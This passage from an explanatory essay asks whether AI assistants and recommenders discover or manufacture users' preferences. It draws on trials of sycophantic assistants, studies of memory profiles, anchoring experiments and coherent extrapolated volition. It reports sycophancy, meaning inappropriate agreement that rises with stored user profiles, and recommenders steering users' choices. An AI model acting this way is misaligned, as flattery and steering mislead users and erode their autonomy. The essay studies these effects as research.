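| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Everyone used ChatGPT every day, so daily use alone can't explain the differences between the groups. But the groups already differed more at the start than chance would usually produce, and the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers adjusted for people's initial choices, but they can't know how those who dropped out would have changed.

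The change may also come from learning. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. Those who talked to the AI also received much more emotional support from it than they expected. Someone who always wanted a supportive listener, and now knows that an AI can be one, has changed their beliefs rather than what they value.

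A third trial varied sycophancy itself. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Most people were more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from the AI, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one.

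That result doesn't show that participants' preferences changed, because each participant was asked about the assistant they had been using. Two people with identical tastes could answer differently because they were judging different assistants. The difference also appeared early in the trial, as one would expect if people simply liked the sycophantic version more. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

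Satisfaction with real-world social life is harder to explain this way, since it isn't a rating of the assistant. Users of the sycophantic version scored 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues link the drop to how closely the assistant matched friends and family in making users feel understood. This suggests that the assistant raised the standard by which users judged other people, which would be a real change in what satisfies them. But the effect is small, and satisfaction wasn't one of the study's main outcomes.

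The researchers did not train the assistant on its participants' ratings in any of the three trials. The trials show that assistants can, within a month, shift what people say they want, but not that training on approval would lead an assistant to seek such shifts.

### Stored profiles

Many assistants now keep notes on each user and add them to later conversations. Suppose someone going through a divorce says in March that they want reassurance, not advice. The assistant saves this in its notes. By June they would prefer advice, but the assistant still offers only reassurance, and they give a thumbs-up to the kindest answers. These ratings seem to confirm the notes, just as a viewer looks consistent once a service stops offering the choices that would reveal a contradiction.

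There is good evidence that profiles make assistants more agreeable. In a test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of an invented user before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and also found that memory profiles tended to increase agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

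Condensing conversations into notes seems to contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with models that reread the earlier chats. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. This may be because a note such as "prefers reassurance" leaves out the circumstances that made it true.

These tests measure what assistants write, not whether a profile keeps a person's tastes from changing. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, names "value lock-in" as a risk of personalization and argues that developers can manage it, but doesn't measure it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing this because it also randomized whether the assistant could see a person's earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed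 the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the assistant or how attached they became. Four weeks may be too short for people's tastes to change enough to make a profile outdated.

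## Whether a coherent set of preferences is discovered or made by the learner

An assistant's note that a user "prefers reassurance" may come true even if the user had no such settled preference when the assistant wrote it.

The general argument that a learner can make the coherent preferences it seems to find has four premises:

1. A person's choices often don't fit any single ordering.
2. A learner that needs an ordering has to decide which conflicts to resolve, and how.
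3. The questions it asks, the options it shows and their order affect the result.
4. The person's later choices tend to follow that result.

If these are true, a person's later consistent choices don't show that they had the ordering beforehand, though they may have.

The earlier experiments on repeated choices support the first premise, since they found both frequent reversals and cycles that noise can't explain.

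### Two learners and one viewer

Suppose a viewer picks action films over biographies, biographies over comedies, and comedies over action films. No ranking fits all three choices, but three rankings fit two of them:

| Ranking | Choice it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Action, biography, comedy | Comedy over action |
| Biography, comedy, action | Action over biography |
| Comedy, action, biography | Biography over comedy |

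Two video services each want to rank three genres for the same viewer. To save time, each asks about only two pairs and infers the third by transitivity. The first learns that the viewer prefers action to biographies and biographies to comedies, and concludes that the viewer prefers action to comedies. The second learns that the viewer prefers biographies to comedies and comedies to action, and concludes that the viewer prefers biographies to action. Neither service's records contain a contradiction, but action comes first in one ranking and last in the other.

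Asking about all three pairs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the viewer makes each of the three choices 70% of the time. A learner that uses the logit formula and asks about each pair equally often will assign the genres equal values and forecast 50% for every pair. But if only 10% of its questions are about comedy and action, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, the best-fitting values are about 0.89 for action, 0.44 for biographies and 0 for comedy. It will forecast that the viewer picks action over comedy 71% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. The viewer's preference for comedy over action has less weight in the fit only because that pair came up less often.

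Suppose each service recommends films according to its ranking, and the viewer's choices gradually come to match that ranking. Each service at first predicts two of the three choices correctly and eventually predicts all three. Under the earlier distinction between learning and steering, all of this improvement is steering. It resembles the rigged learning of the child who chose which parent to ask, except that neither service needs to benefit more from one answer than another.

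The example depends on the three conflicting choices being equally firm. If the viewer picked comedy over action only 55% of the time and made the other two choices 90% of the time, most methods would overrule the weak choice, and the two services would probably agree if they collected choices on every pair. A learner can also avoid forcing a ranking. It might find that the viewer wants comedies on weekdays and action at weekends, or it could record the conflict and prompt the viewer about it. So the second premise applies only to learners designed to produce a single ordering, which include any system that gives each item one fixed score.

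### Coherent arbitrariness

The example assumes that the viewer comes to follow the service's ranking. The most influential evidence that people's choices can become orderly around an arbitrary starting point comes from experiments on prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of these answers could lead to real purchases.

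The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. So their valuations were in a sensible order, although the general level depended on an irrelevant number, which economists call an anchor.

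The arbitrary level also affects real choices. Given a choice between the keyboard and $30, someone who would pay at most $16 for the keyboard would take the money, while someone who would pay $56 would take the keyboard.

To explain the pattern, Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If asked about $25, the student could reasonably say yes or no to either. But once the student agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, the rare one must be worth more than $25. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all their choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if the first choice was arbitrary.

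In another experiment, the order of the questions changed people's prices. Ninety students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some started with the shortest noise and others with the longest. Their average prices were:

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
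| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, but the students who started with the shortest noise wanted more for five minutes of noise than the other group wanted for ten.

A further experiment tested whether later anchors would undo the effect of the first. Forty-four students heard three different noises and considered a suggested payment before naming a price for each. The suggestions were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for some students and the reverse for others, so both groups had seen the same three numbers by the third noise. The first suggestion still had more influence than the most recent one. For the third noise, students who had started with 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45.

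### Replications

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. Those who first considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who first considered 10 cents, compared with 50% more in the original. The 29% gap could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped capping answers at just over a euro.

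Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, objected that these results were entirely consistent with the original. The two positions are compatible because the Bologna estimate was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71 that includes zero and overlaps the likely range of the original effect. The experiment was too small to settle the question, and the data from the original noise experiment are lost.

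Results for ordinary products vary too. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe a Swedish study that found anchoring for five of six products and an American study that found it for none. In their own first experiment, students with the highest numbers would pay 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as those with the lowest, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original study. Yoon and colleagues also varied the source of the number, the way they recruited people and the cover story, but none of these explained why earlier studies disagreed.

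Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to produce a price, so that everyone could see it was random. Those who rolled high numbers then wanted an average of €6.07 for a bottle of wine, not significantly more than the €5.79 wanted by those who rolled low numbers.

The meta-analysis of 53 valuation studies that Maniadis describes in *Anchoring in Economics* found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis, found a large effect, but it covers numerical judgements of all kinds. In the valuation studies, the effect was stronger when the anchor wasn't random. People have reason to think that a recommender's prediction or recommendation contains information, so they are more likely to follow it than a random number, but some of its influence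 may be sensible learning rather than arbitrary.

### Constructed preferences

Research on anchoring is part of a wider literature on constructed preferences, the idea that people often work out what they want when asked instead of recalling an answer they already have. Kanwal and Tran review this research and conclude that asking about preferences helps to form them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes its results as a survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. People's answers also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Two learners could therefore show someone the same options in the same order and get different rankings because one asked for ratings and the other for choices.

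Ariely and colleagues took the idea further in the three studies of *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*. They found that people sometimes didn't know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. A learner that asks such a person whether they want more may get a clear answer even though the person hadn't decided before being asked.

Despite these findings, people may still have preferences to discover. Schrater modeled an agent that is unsure how much it likes items compared with money and learns this rationally from experience. The model produces both normal and anomalous demand curves. Some apparently arbitrary prices could therefore come from people who are still learning what they like.

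The least certain premise concerns how far people follow someone else's resolution of their conflicting preferences. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how arbitrary influences on a first decision can persist through later decisions and create stable patterns of choice. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people came to favour a face they had rejected, support this. But these experiments didn't start with people whose preferences formed a cycle, or assign them to learners that resolved the cycle differently. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when they are initially weak or uncertain. That may not describe someone whose choices form a cycle but are equally firm.

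### Extrapolated and repaired preferences

Some proposals would have AI serve what people would want under better conditions instead of what they choose now. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a superintelligent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defines it as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". The AI would model how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and act where those wishes agreed.

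"Coherent" here refers to agreement between people, but Yudkowsky also discusses conflicts within one person. Someone's volition is *muddled* if they would reject a banana when they had one and complain when they didn't. It has *spread* if nobody can predict what they would want, because it depends on chance or on too many details. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

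This proposal avoids part of the argument about manufactured coherence. When muddle and spread are too great, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. A viewer whose preferences form a stable cycle even with full information would presumably count as muddled, so the AI would not be allowed to pick one of the three rankings for them.

But someone has to specify how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. In that case, any of them would do as long as it led to a good place to live. That may be a reasonable standard for a good future, but adopting it means giving up the claim that the procedure finds the one thing humanity really wanted. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points, using the predicted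 opinions of humane philosophers, to see whether one stands out. But to predict those opinions, the AI would already need the kind of procedure that the survey was meant to choose.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values don't converge among the main objections. It also describes the procedure as a way of generating the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, so the preferences it represents can't be cyclic. But Yudkowsky (2004) observed in a mailing list message, *Re: Collective Volition*, that people aren't expected utility maximizers at all, so the procedure would at some point have to turn wishes that don't fit a utility function into ones that do. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, credited Yudkowsky with no longer relying on undefined terms such as "good" and "mistaken", but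 objected that the theory neglected politics in the period before such an AI exists. Politics matters here if the choice of starting definition affects the result.

A less ambitious approach would be to repair a person's inconsistent preferences before optimizing them. The designer needs a rule for this, and several seem reasonable, such as ignoring the weakest choice in a cycle, the oldest or the hastiest. Suppose the viewer's choice of comedy over action is the weakest, the choice of action over biographies is the oldest, and the choice of biographies over comedy was the hastiest. The first rule then makes action the favourite, the second makes it biographies, and the third makes it comedy. The viewer's choices don't determine which rule to use.

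### Errors, outside causes and endorsement

The argument should not extend to every correction, because some corrections change a person's choice without giving them a new desire. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. If someone tells Fred and he switches to box B, he still wants the diamond and has only corrected his belief about where it is.

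People also correct some inconsistencies willingly. Brown cites an experiment in which researchers let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. With no incentive, 78% set limits and were still using them weeks later, and the group's screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. A recommender would have had good grounds for treating their earlier scrolling as an error.

Fred's further goal and the limits the phone users set for themselves show which of their conflicting choices was the mistake. The cycle of films has nothing comparable unless the viewer offers a reason. Removing a contradiction doesn't by itself correct the mistake. In one of the noise experiments, whenever someone named a minimum price, a computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more. If the answers conflicted with the price, the computer pointed this out and asked them to reconsider.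 The corrected prices still depended on the price first suggested to them, averaging 60 cents after a suggestion of 50 cents and 40 cents after a suggestion of 10.

Another reply is that all preferences have outside causes. People get their tastes from parents, friends and accidents, and we still consider those tastes real. Yudkowsky argues that a physical explanation for why someone values something doesn't devalue it. He is right, so a preference isn't worthless just because a recommender caused it. But this doesn't help a company that justifies its recommendations by saying that they match what its users want. The two video services started with the same viewer and recommend different films by the end of the year, yet both could truthfully say this. The company needs some other reason for choosing one ranking over another.

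A trader who exploits the viewer's cycle can also end up making them consistent. Suppose the viewer owns a comedy and pays a penny to swap it for a biography, another to swap the biography for an action film, and a third to swap the action film for the comedy. They have the same film as before and three fewer pennies. After a few rounds they notice and refuse a swap. If they refuse to give up the action film, their remaining choices rank action first. If they refuse one swap earlier and keep the biography, their remaining choices rank biographies first. Their choices are consistent in both cases, but their new favourite depends on which swap they refused. The trader stops making money once the viewer is consistent and so has a reason to prevent it, whereas a recommender may get more accurate predictions, and perhaps more clicks, by making the viewer consistent.

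The best reply may be that a preference ordering can be created and still be the person's own. Brown argues that people partly create themselves by deciding which desires to endorse. He imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and realizes she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. The question helped create her desire to paint, but that desire may be the most authentic one she has.

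Brown thinks recommenders can play the same role as the colleague. He describes a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. She used the recommendations to ask herself a question that only she could answer, rather than simply accepting what they implied.

On this view, self-creation still has limits. Brown says it would be strange for someone to turn themselves into a person suited to pursuits they naturally avoid. Even if the lawyer had no desire to paint before the conversation, there may already have been facts about whether painting would suit her. A learner could therefore discover which preference ordering a person would do well with before that ordering exists. Because consistent preferences wouldn't be enough to show this, the learner's designers would need evidence of how people fare, such as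 whether former lawyers are still glad to be painting years later.

### Tests for discovery and manufacture

One viewer can't have a separate first year with each of two services, so a company would have to compare groups. It could find several thousand people with the same cycle and randomly assign them to learners that ask different questions and resolve conflicts by different rules. If 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second end up ranking action films first, then for at least 70% of these people, whether action films came first depended on the learner.

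If both groups end up with the same ranking, the case for discovery is stronger, but the learners may share an influence. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against each other in auctions to be paid for listening to a noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within most groups moved closer together. But groups that had first considered an anchor price of $1 earned an average of 59 cents per noise, against 8 cents for groups whose anchor was 10 cents. Someone who compared two groups with the same anchor could have mistaken their agreement for the discovery of a true price. In the wine experiment by Ioannidis and colleagues, people's valuations also became more alike within each trading group, even though the anchor had no initial effect. Independent learners would need different questions, catalogues and training data, and users who don't influence each other.

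Removing the system tests whether people stay consistent without it. If they return to their old cycle within a month, their consistency depended on the system, perhaps because it hid some options or kept reminding them of earlier choices. If they remain consistent, they no longer need the system, but it may still have produced the ordering. In the noise experiments, the effect of the first number showed no sign of fading over nine rounds, though the rounds took less than half an hour in total. A company would need to wait much longer and account for other influences that continue after its own stops.

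Options the system never showed make a useful test because people can't choose between them just by remembering past choices. A person who has only learned to put action above comedy may have no consistent view about new films, or may contradict the ranking on a pair that the learner never tested. A test of this kind showed the limits of anchoring in one of the noise experiments, where students ranked eleven annoyances, including the noise, a missed bus and a spoiled carton of milk. Students with higher anchors had demanded more money to hear the noise, but they didn't rank it as any more annoying.

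Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A recommender that gives someone a taste for jazz will also affect how they choose among jazz records they have never heard. In the experiment with three different sounds, the anchors carried over to unfamiliar noises. A genuine preference can also be narrow, so failing the test doesn't prove that the learner made the preference.

A randomized control group that answers the same questions but receives no recommendations based on the answers can show how much of the change is due to the learner. A further group that answers no questions until the end could show the effect of the questions themselves. The control group's preference ordering isn't necessarily the true one, because those people have also been answering questions in some order and may have settled conflicts among their preferences as they went. In the noise experiment that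 included a group with no suggested price, this group asked for 44 cents on average. That figure is a baseline for measuring the effect of an anchor, but nothing shows that it was what the noise was really worth to them.

Finally, the company could tell people how the ordering came about and then ask whether they accept it. The viewer would need to know that their choices once formed a cycle, which choice the service overruled, and that another service would have given them a different favourite. Brown's example of Farah shows why the explanation matters. Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, and distances herself from her conservative relatives. If the software chose the content because of her neighbourhood, she has distanced herself because of a false belief about her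 own behaviour. Her approval of the change would mean more if she knew why she was shown that content.

A person's refusal should carry a lot of weight. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their decision should stand, because people are too unreliable and too fond of interfering to overrule them. But a refusal doesn't always show that a change would be bad. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress.

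Users' approval of an ordering can't show that it existed before the learner. The viewers of both services might learn how their rankings were formed and still prefer them. The company could then fairly say that its users accept their rankings, but not that it had discovered them. If the two groups also rejected each other's rankings, the choice between services would be normatively ambiguous, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob.
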